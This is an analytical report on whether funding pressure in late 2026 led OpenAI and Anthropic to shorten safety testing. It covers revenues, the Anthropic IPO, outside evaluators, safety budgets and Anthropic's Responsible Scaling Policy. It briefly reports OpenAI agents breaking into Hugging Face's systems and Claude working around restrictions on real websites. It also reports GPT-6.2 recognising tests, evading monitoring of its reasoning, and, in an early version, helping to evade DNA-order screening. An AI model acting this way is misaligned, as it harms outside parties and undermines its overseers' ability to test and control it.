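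By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, or a little over $4 billion a month. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below the company's plans, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Monthly revenue was about twice what it had been in March, so most of the year's growth must have come before October. OpenAI replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing quickly, but it would not explain how it calculates its annualised figure.

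OpenAI was less short of money than the unfilled round suggests. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, almost exactly what Anthropic held in cash in the middle of the year, but didn't specify how much of OpenAI's total was cash. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026. At that rate, $130 billion would last nearly three years, though its Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027.

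The $9 billion still missing from the round at the start of November would have paid for about ten weeks of OpenAI's cash burn. Even if each week of delay to a new model carried a 5 per cent chance of losing all $9 billion, which is surely too high, the expected cost would be $450 million a week, or about half of what OpenAI takes in from customers in that time. The deadline effect should therefore have been smaller than the ordinary cost of lost sales. A failed round would also have been embarrassing and could have lowered the price of a 2027 listing. That potential loss was larger and was probably what worried OpenAI, but a few weeks' difference in a November launch date would matter less to a listing several months away.

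### Anthropic's offering on a bad day for the market

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). At that price the company was worth $1.5 trillion, the Associated Press reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May.

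Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at just over $97. The main American indexes fell to seven-month lows that same day because of worries about AI, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Investors paid the higher price even though Anthropic had lost $104 billion between January and September, a loss that came largely from a single exceptional charge.

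The offering's success on such a poor day is strong evidence that Anthropic had little reason to fear losing access to funding that autumn. Anthropic also had no need to bring the sale forward, because it had started the process months before the October sell-off.

Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, feared in April that OpenAI would look worse if Anthropic's accounts came out first, and that seems to have happened. Ma relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's preparations had overshadowed OpenAI's round, and Anthropic's filing showed fast-growing revenue the week OpenAI's investors had to decide. Altman told the news site Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, and this was true of Anthropic's shares.

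The gap between the two companies' valuations had widened sharply since the spring, when Anthropic's was about 13 per cent higher than OpenAI's. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45 per cent above the offer price, which implies a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion, while OpenAI was struggling to find investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In economic models of AI races, firms take more risks when the leader's reward grows relative to everyone else's. If those models are right, the widening gap encouraged both labs to hurry in late 2026, even though investors were more nervous about AI as a whole.

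### How long outsiders tested the new models

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before the worst of the funding trouble. Fortune (2026) reported a rare delay in publishing the announcement, and OpenAI kept changing the benchmark scores in it. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent in about three hours, then rose to 83 per cent the next day. OpenAI said changes between a draft and the final version were normal. The delay and revisions suggest that staff were rushing to finish the announcement, but the scores were there to advertise the model and aren't evidence of how long anyone had tested its safety.

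OpenAI added at least one safety test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. It was ready about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so a bad accident can evidently change a lab's testing quickly. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 48 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and zero for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

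GPT-6.2 Astra is more useful for judging the effect of tight funding, because OpenAI finished and launched it while its funding round was going badly. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after getting access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

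In April, just after OpenAI had closed its $122 billion round, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. It therefore got more than twice as long when OpenAI was struggling to raise money as it had when investors were generous. If scarce money shortened testing, SecureBio would have been expected to get less time. But this comparison covers only one tester and two models, and the eight days may include only the time SecureBio spent testing, not all the days it had access. The longer period is also still below the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice.

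SecureBio found a serious weakness when it tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, earlier models had refused every such request, but the first version of Astra refused only 2.1 per cent. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards that customers would get had refused them throughout.

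SecureBio reported the weakness after four days, so an eight-day test might have caught it too. The longer schedule left time for OpenAI to change the model and for SecureBio to test it again. A lab with a fixed launch date can easily cut that extra time, because it can still truthfully say that outsiders tested the model.

OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra with some known problems. Its staff had found that the new models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards less well than before, and adjusted which risky requests the models refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this adjustment only partly solved the problem. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Both changes make the other test results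 harder to trust.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) classed both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. A more cautious company might have waited until it could monitor the model better, but the decision to release doesn't show that investors hurried OpenAI, because labs released models with similar warnings when money was plentiful.

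OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* stressed professional work, efficiency and lower costs, as a company would if it needed more business customers. The launch doesn't seem to have worked very well. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. The Wall Street Journal's report partly blamed the model's reception for OpenAI's flat revenue. The reception can explain only a small part of it, because revenue had been flat for two months and GPT-6.2 had been on sale for only 13 days by the end of November.

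Anthropic was releasing models at least as readily. Opus 5.5 was available by October. Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November, and by the 17th the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic thus released its best public model after filing its S-1 and before pricing its shares. A strong new model would have pleased investors, but demand for the shares was already heavy, and the published accounts could not include the model's sales. To tell whether the offering affected testing, researchers would need to compare how long outside testers had with Fable 5.2 and with Opus 4.6, which the UK institute had tested for three working days in February.

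### Evaluators, internet access and three dismissals

Both labs gave outside evaluators more access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

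The September alarm explains the change at both companies better than their finances do. OpenAI made its agreements while its funding round was still unfilled, so tight funding did not stop it from accepting more scrutiny. A lab that planned to cut its testing would be taking a risk by letting outsiders watch. The agreements were also a small concession, because embedded evaluators don't by themselves delay a launch, and Amodei had promised this kind of access in September, which put pressure on OpenAI to match it.

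Anthropic's suspension of live internet access for all its internal evaluations was more disruptive. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also announced the suspension.

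The suspension protects outsiders, but it could make some tests less realistic, since a model that customers will use on the open web may behave differently in a closed copy of the web. Anthropic made this tradeoff about six weeks before its shares started trading. Its ample funding may have made the decision easier, and the coming offering may have made another incident seem more damaging. A company without ample funding or a coming offering might have done the same after finding that its tests were affecting other people's websites.

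On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he regarded talking to METR as part of his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

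It is unclear from the public accounts who was right. A shortage of money is an unlikely reason for the dismissals, because the dispute was over confidential information and three salaries are trivial to a company burning $45 billion a year. The dismissals could have weakened OpenAI's safety work, though. The researchers wrote that they feared staff had become less willing to disagree openly about safety, and nervous testers may not report problems that could delay a launch. Five weeks later OpenAI announced its agreement with METR, the organisation at the centre of Korbak's account. The company may have wanted outside scrutiny only through official channels.

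### What happened compared with what people predicted

The timing of some OpenAI releases offers some support for the view that labs rush releases when a funding window is closing. OpenAI published the safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day Anthropic filed its S-1, four days before OpenAI's own investors had to commit. It launched GPT-6.2 the day before Anthropic priced its shares. A company that wanted to impress investors, or distract them from a rival, might well have chosen those days.

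The reports on OpenAI's round and Anthropic's listing do not link any model's release date to the state of the market. The only date they link to it is that of OpenAI's own listing, which was delayed. The timing of GPT-6.2 Astra also fits poorly with the view that tighter funding leads labs to rush releases. OpenAI had a version good enough to give SecureBio on 26 October, and a model meant to win over investors would have been most valuable that week, but OpenAI released it 18 days after the deadline. OpenAI could have shown the model to investors privately, but in that case it had no need to rush the public launch.

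There was little sign of a slower race either. OpenAI launched GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 in less than 11 weeks. The labs had reserved their computing capacity long before October, so this is not a fair test of whether scarce money slows development. But the autumn is evidence against the claim that labs slow down as soon as investors value the industry less.

The evidence best fits the view that labs time their releases mainly in response to rivals. Anthropic had more money than it could quickly spend and OpenAI was having trouble raising any, yet both released strong models in November. Google released its Neon model late that month, a few weeks after Alphabet's worst day on the stock market, and Amazon released its open model Ergo at the start of December. The four companies had very different finances but launched these models within about a month. Labs release models so often that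 some clustering is inevitable, but there was no obvious difference in pace between OpenAI and Anthropic.

SecureBio got more time to test GPT-6.2 than it had in April, even though OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic. If competition alone had set the schedule, the test should have been at least as rushed as the April one, so something else seems to have allowed longer testing.

### Other explanations for the autumn

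The break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made safety a public issue just before funding tightened. Skimping on testing would have drawn far more criticism in October than in April. This public alarm could have hidden any tendency for fear of losing funding to shorten tests. SecureBio's extra days show that testing can get longer during a funding squeeze, but not what would have happened without the alarm.

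Government attention probably had a similar effect. Earlier in 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The security news site teiss reported that OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 while it worked with the administration on how releases should be handled. Altman thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing his customers. This is a clear case of a launch being delayed in 2026, and the cause was political. If OpenAI planned its later launches around a similar period of government access, outside testers could also have gained time.

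Securities law makes Anthropic hard to compare with OpenAI. American law limits how a company can promote itself before selling shares to the public, and buyers can sue if its registration statement is misleading. Anthropic therefore had legal reasons to disclose problems and avoid a reckless launch that autumn. OpenAI had postponed its listing, so it was under less of this pressure. If Anthropic behaved more carefully, securities law might explain that as much as its finances do. The effect could fade now that the offering is over, although a listed company still has to report to its shareholders.

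Rivals' launches also affect the comparison. OpenAI had reason to respond to Fable 5.2 in November regardless of what investors thought, and it could not have known months ahead exactly how strong that model would be. A lab can release a nearly finished model a week or two early to respond to a competitor, so a launch that seems timed to a funding deadline may be a response to another launch that week.

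Most of the work on these models also came before funding was tightest. Anthropic started its registration in June. By the time Alphabet's shares collapsed on 29 October, SecureBio already had GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI must have set aside the computing power and staff to build it well before then. The sell-off could have changed the last two or three weeks of testing and the launch date, but very little else about the model. OpenAI's bankers had warned it in June, early enough to affect its autumn plans, so the longer test of GPT-6.2 is somewhat more informative. The models that labs began planning after October will mostly come out in 2027.

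## What labs spend on safety and what they cut when money runs short

OpenAI and Anthropic announce their launches but don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if either lab cut safety spending without moving a launch date.

### Safety in the accounts

American companies usually sort their operating costs by function, such as serving customers, research and development, sales, and administration. Most safety work counts as research and development, though monitoring accounts for misuse may count as a cost of serving customers. No accounting rule requires a separate figure for safety. But a listed company must disclose significant costs that its top decision-maker regularly reviews, so if Anthropic went public, it might have to disclose a large safety budget that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regularly reviewed.

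Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a figure for its safety spending yet. Rijo and Mowshowitz both went through its filings in detail, and neither mentions one, though it would have been news. Anthropic did disclose the cost of its donation-matching programme, which Rijo reports as $2.0 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026. Without that charge, its $567 million operating loss would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion.

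The figures reported from SpaceX's filing are broken down by business, so they give an idea of what xAI costs to run and equip, but not what it spends on testing its Grok models. OpenAI hasn't published a registration statement, but Zitron made its 2025 accounts public. Cape Fear Advisors found in those accounts that close to half of the year's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Safety spending is an unspecified part of the $19.18 billion for research and development.

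Independent estimates also lack a figure for safety spending. Epoch AI has no category for it, even for MiniMax and Z.ai, two publicly traded Chinese developers.

A deep cut to safety spending could easily go unnoticed in totals this large. Suppose OpenAI had employed 200 safety researchers in 2025 at $1.5 million each, including their computing. They would have cost $300 million, or 1.6 per cent of its research and development spending. Dismissing half of them would have reduced the total by 0.8 per cent, while other research costs were growing much faster.

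### Why published percentages are unreliable

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 20 other researchers called on AI companies to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It would be hard to tell whether a lab had done so, because the share depends on what the lab counts as safety spending and which total it compares that spending with.

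A hypothetical lab splits 100 units of computing evenly between customers and research. It spends one of the research units on alignment research, one on testing models for dangerous abilities and six on training models to behave well. It uses five of the customer units to run filters that block dangerous requests.

| What the lab counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- |
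| Alignment research | All computing | 1% |
| Alignment research and testing | Research computing | 4% |
| Alignment research, testing and filters | All computing | 7% |
| Alignment research, testing and behaviour training | Research computing | 16% |

All four percentages are correct. The biggest disagreement is over whether behaviour training counts as safety spending, since the methods that teach a model to refuse a bomb recipe also teach it to follow instructions, which customers pay for. Safety researchers helped develop training on human ratings, which later helped make ChatGPT a success. A lab short of money would have good reason to keep funding that kind of safety work.

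Safety spending can also fall because the work has become cheaper. Early in 2025, Anthropic published a system of filters that added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. A year later it had a version that added about 1 per cent and was harder to get around. For every $1 billion of computing spent on serving customers, filtering would cost about $10 million instead of $240 million. Safety spending would fall sharply even though protection had improved.

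### Counting people, computing and papers

Staff counts are easier to obtain than budgets. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, and that departures had cut the number to about 16. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in late 2023 and 1,700 by the following September. By these figures, the group shrank from about 4 per cent of the company to about 1 per cent. Most of those who left did so by choice during a boom, so the drop is not evidence of a budget cut. OpenAI could also reply that many other employees worked on safety outside this group.

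Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of safety work as AI does more of it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A lab could therefore run more evaluations with fewer evaluators, but it would depend more on the systems it was evaluating, and Anthropic warned that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research. Ten people supervising a thousand agents may get through more tests than a hundred people working without them, but I doubt an investor could tell from headcount whether they would catch as many problems.

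The share of a lab's computing used for safety avoids this problem, since both human researchers and AI agents need chips to run experiments. It is probably the best substitute for a safety budget if the lab defines it the same way every year. But labs rarely publish this share, and it is a poor measure of the quality of the research. Much alignment research uses small models or examines the internal workings of existing ones, which takes far less computing than training a new model.

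Published papers are the easiest part of labs' safety work to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2 per cent of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month combined. Papers appear months after the work, so a cut made in October might not affect the count until the following summer. The count could also fall because labs withhold more results, even if they do as much research. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers for competitive reasons.

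### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This gives its directors legal protection if they turn down revenue, but it doesn't commit them to turning down any particular amount.

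The clearest example of lost business in the filing comes from Anthropic's limits on how customers may use its models. The company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and that the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections. It also told investors that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

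Refusing a customer is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue on principle. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would protect testing time, because delaying a model helps rivals reach the frontier first in a way that refusing a customer doesn't. Anthropic's IPO filing is less reassuring about whether it would accept such a delay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic also conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

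Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reported similar doubts from critics two days after the shares began trading.

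Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wanted Anthropic to publish a second document on risks to the public. Delaware law already requires the company to report on its public benefit, but Chakravorti argued that its disclosures describe effort instead of results. The first of five goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is to solve the technical problems of AI safety. A consistent spending figure would at least let readers measure that effort from year to year.

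Chakravorti's complaint matters because a lab that counts only its own losses will spend too little on safety, and the harm to others could be enormous. As Nolan reports, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

In Anthropic's defence, an S-1 is a poor place to look for promises of sacrifice, because lawyers write it to protect the company from lawsuits and a specific pledge to delay models would create a new way to be sued. The founders also control 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so disappointed investors can't vote them out. Some investors did want more caution. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged the company to pause the offering until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the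 pace of development. Anthropic went ahead, and buyers who had received 69,800 words about the risks paid more than the planned price range.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was meant to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

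The pledge was less generous than it sounded because it covered only computing secured by July 2023, and OpenAI's capacity grew quickly afterwards. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, later put that capacity at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. OpenAI may also have been counting capacity it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share higher, but it never published its method.

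Even so, the team apparently didn't get it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget never came close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike and Sutskever both left that month. Leike wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

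OpenAI closed two more teams over the next two years. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Mission Alignment closed in February 2026. It had only six or seven people, who mostly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI gave them other roles, made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", and called the change a routine reorganisation. Critics often list all three closures together, but the third probably had little effect on how OpenAI tests its models.

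| Date | OpenAI's decision | Funding at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Promises computing to Superalignment | Six months after Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment |
| May 2024 | Closes Superalignment | Staff had recently been selling shares at a valuation above $80 billion |
| October 2024 | Closes AGI Readiness | Three weeks after announcing $6.6 billion |
| February 2026 | Closes Mission Alignment | Weeks before closing its $122 billion round |

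OpenAI had enough money on all of these dates, but it was short of chips, which were scarce across the industry in 2023 and 2024. Any chips the Superalignment team used were unavailable to the product teams. Company politics mattered too, because Sutskever, who led the team, had joined the board members who briefly removed Altman in November 2023. That made the team unlikely to win many arguments over resources.

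A downturn might even help a team like Superalignment get computing power. In Amodei's stylised budget, weak sales leave a lab with more capacity for research than it planned. The safety team would then be asking for chips that nobody else urgently needed, although its salaries would be harder to justify.

### Companies that did run short

A lab short of money can cut some costs more easily than others. Anthropic has promised minimum payments for computing regardless of demand, and Mills reports that the company has warned that missing some obligations could trigger defaults on others and endanger its access to computing. Cutting salaries carries no such penalty, so a lab short of money would probably keep paying its cloud bills and dismiss staff.

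Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, laid off staff only after it had fallen behind on bills, borrowed money and sold a business. It had raised $101 million in October 2022. For 2023 it expected to spend $99 million on computing and $54 million on wages and other costs, against $11 million in revenue, according to figures Forbes obtained. By that summer it was underpaying Amazon for cloud computing, and it also fell behind on payroll taxes. Intel lent it $50 million in the autumn. Early in 2024 Stability sold Clipdrop, an image-editing business it had bought a year before. Its chief executive and several leading researchers left in March, and it laid off about 10 per cent of its staff in April. New investors put in about $80 million that June, and suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt.

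So the company stopped paying its suppliers well before it made its main job cuts. Amazon presumably preferred a customer that paid late to one that went bankrupt. A frontier lab that owed tens of billions of dollars might have even more bargaining power, because its suppliers couldn't easily find another customer for that many chips.

Stability also kept releasing models. It made the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium public on 12 June 2024, about two weeks before it announced the rescue. Users found that the model often produced mangled human bodies, and Stability admitted within weeks that the model had fallen short of expectations. The company seems to have rushed the release because it was desperate for money, though the investors had probably agreed terms before seeing the public's reaction. Many users blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. If they were right, Stability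 had kept a cheap safety measure and skimped on quality. Nobody seems to have reported whether its safety staff lost their jobs at a higher rate than other staff.

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, is of limited use as evidence about safety cuts. It had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and wasn't bankrupt, but it had little revenue and no obvious way to pay for much larger models. It released Inflection-2.5 on 7 March 2024. Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the founders, and most of the roughly 70 employees followed. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license the models. Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models and turned to selling software to businesses. Its safety work moved with its researchers, so there was no separate cut to measure. A richer company may hire a failing lab's staff before the lab shrinks its safety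 team.

Two larger companies, neither a frontier lab, offer better evidence of which safety jobs are cut first. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 with about $13 billion of debt and dismissed roughly half its staff within days. Yoel Roth, its head of trust and safety, wrote that his department lost only about 15 per cent of its staff, with front-line moderators affected least. But Twitter dismissed nearly all of a team that studied harm from its own algorithms. Microsoft laid off 10,000 people in early 2023, fewer than 5 per cent of its employees. It cut the last seven members of its ethics and society team, which once had about 30, but kept its central Office of Responsible AI.

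In both companies, the people who dealt with immediate problems or formal rules fared better than those who looked for harms that nobody had complained about yet. Two cases don't establish a rule, since small teams can disappear in any reorganisation. But I would expect this pattern, because advertisers notice within a week when moderators are gone, while no customer would notice a missing research project. At an AI lab, account monitoring and security would probably survive longest, and research on models that don't exist yet would be most at risk. The studies of workplace injuries likewise found that companies short of cash cut safety spending where the results were slow to appear.

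OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 doesn't belong with these cases, because it came out of a dispute over confidential information.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

If labs cut their own safety research, outside groups could continue it. Many of these groups depend on donors who made their money in technology, and several of the most important donors have owned shares in the labs. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. He is a main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field. Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next round in 2022.

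Bankman-Fried's collapse is the best evidence so far of what happens when such a donor fails. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, paid for the Future Fund, which began making grants in February 2022 and had committed about $160 million by September, part of it to AI safety. On 10 November the fund's whole staff resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some groups had already hired people or signed leases expecting the money.

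FTX's bankruptcy put at risk even grants that non-profits had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover payments it made shortly before it failed. The Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4 around that time, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. In 2023 FTX's lawyers asked a court for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety.

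The other big donor could not fill the gap straight away. Much of Moskovitz's wealth was in Meta, whose shares fell by almost two-thirds in 2022. Open Philanthropy invited applications from stranded FTX grantees, but until late January 2023 it also paused most new commitments in the part of its giving that covered AI safety, while it decided how much to raise its standards. Having two donors offered much less protection than it seemed to, because cryptocurrencies and technology shares had fallen together.

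The lasting damage is hard to measure. ChatGPT appeared less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy and brought the field far more attention, which helped it raise money and recruit. The Alignment Research Center's work on GPT-4 also continued. If interest in AI had collapsed along with FTX, the recovery would surely have been slower.

A downturn centred on AI could shrink the budgets of outside evaluators at the same time as labs are cutting their own testers. Suppose an evaluation group gets 80 per cent of its budget from donors who give a fixed share of their wealth each year, and all that wealth is in AI shares. If the shares fall by 60 per cent, the group loses 48 per cent of its budget. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute don't have this problem, although a recession can hurt public budgets too.

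Safety funding has become more exposed to the value of AI companies since 2022. The OpenAI Foundation, which plans to fund work on AI's risks as well as health research, held about 26 per cent of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and that its founders have committed to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. At the offering price, 5 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $75 billion. Only some of that will go to safety, but even a small fraction could pay for more outside research than the field has ever had.

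Donors who expect a downturn can sell shares while prices are high and pay grants several years in advance. Anthropic's insiders may have to wait, since insiders usually can't sell for some months after a company lists. A safety group that has been promised shares but has no cash is in much the same position as the Future Fund's grantees were in October 2022, just before FTX collapsed.

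## Whether contracts, company rules and laws can protect testing time

A lab could protect testing time from a funding squeeze by promising its testers a fixed number of weeks with every model. No frontier lab seems to have done so. Labs have published rules about which dangers they will test for and who approves a release, and most of the laws that apply to them set similar requirements. A lab can meet these requirements whether it spends a week on testing or three months.

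Known contracts don't protect testing time. An investor could agree to move a funding deadline if testing overruns, but nobody seems to have published an investment contract with such a clause. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish what they find, but their agreements don't let them hold back a launch.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained the strongest promise any lab made. The policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

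Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no minimum testing time, but it did set how often the company had to reassess its models. Anthropic found that a three-month cycle pushed its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations, and it lengthened the cycle to six months in October 2024. This suggests that a badly chosen timing rule can make testing worse.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections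 are as good. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one.

Anthropic's promises are weakest in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic wouldn't have a clear lead, and its promise to match everyone else's safety no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic also judges whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

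Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was also more transparent, since it added regular risk reports and public safety goals.

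Many outsiders saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and that many expected Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic kept the promise as its valuation rose from about $4 billion to at least $183 billion, then dropped it in the month it raised money at a $380 billion valuation. The article accepts that this timing can't prove a motive.

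Anthropic gave up the promise 12 days after closing a $30 billion funding round on 12 February, so its own explanation, competition, fits better than a shortage of money. But the episode also shows that the promise would have offered little protection in a real funding squeeze, because the company could remove it when keeping it became inconvenient.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. The July 2026 version was the fourth revision since February.

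The same two executives decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust normally hear about the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already pose. This check is useful because a lab in a hurry would probably use that argument. Outside review does less to slow a launch, because Anthropic doesn't have to hold a model until a risk report is ready. It publishes these reports every three to six months and asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one.

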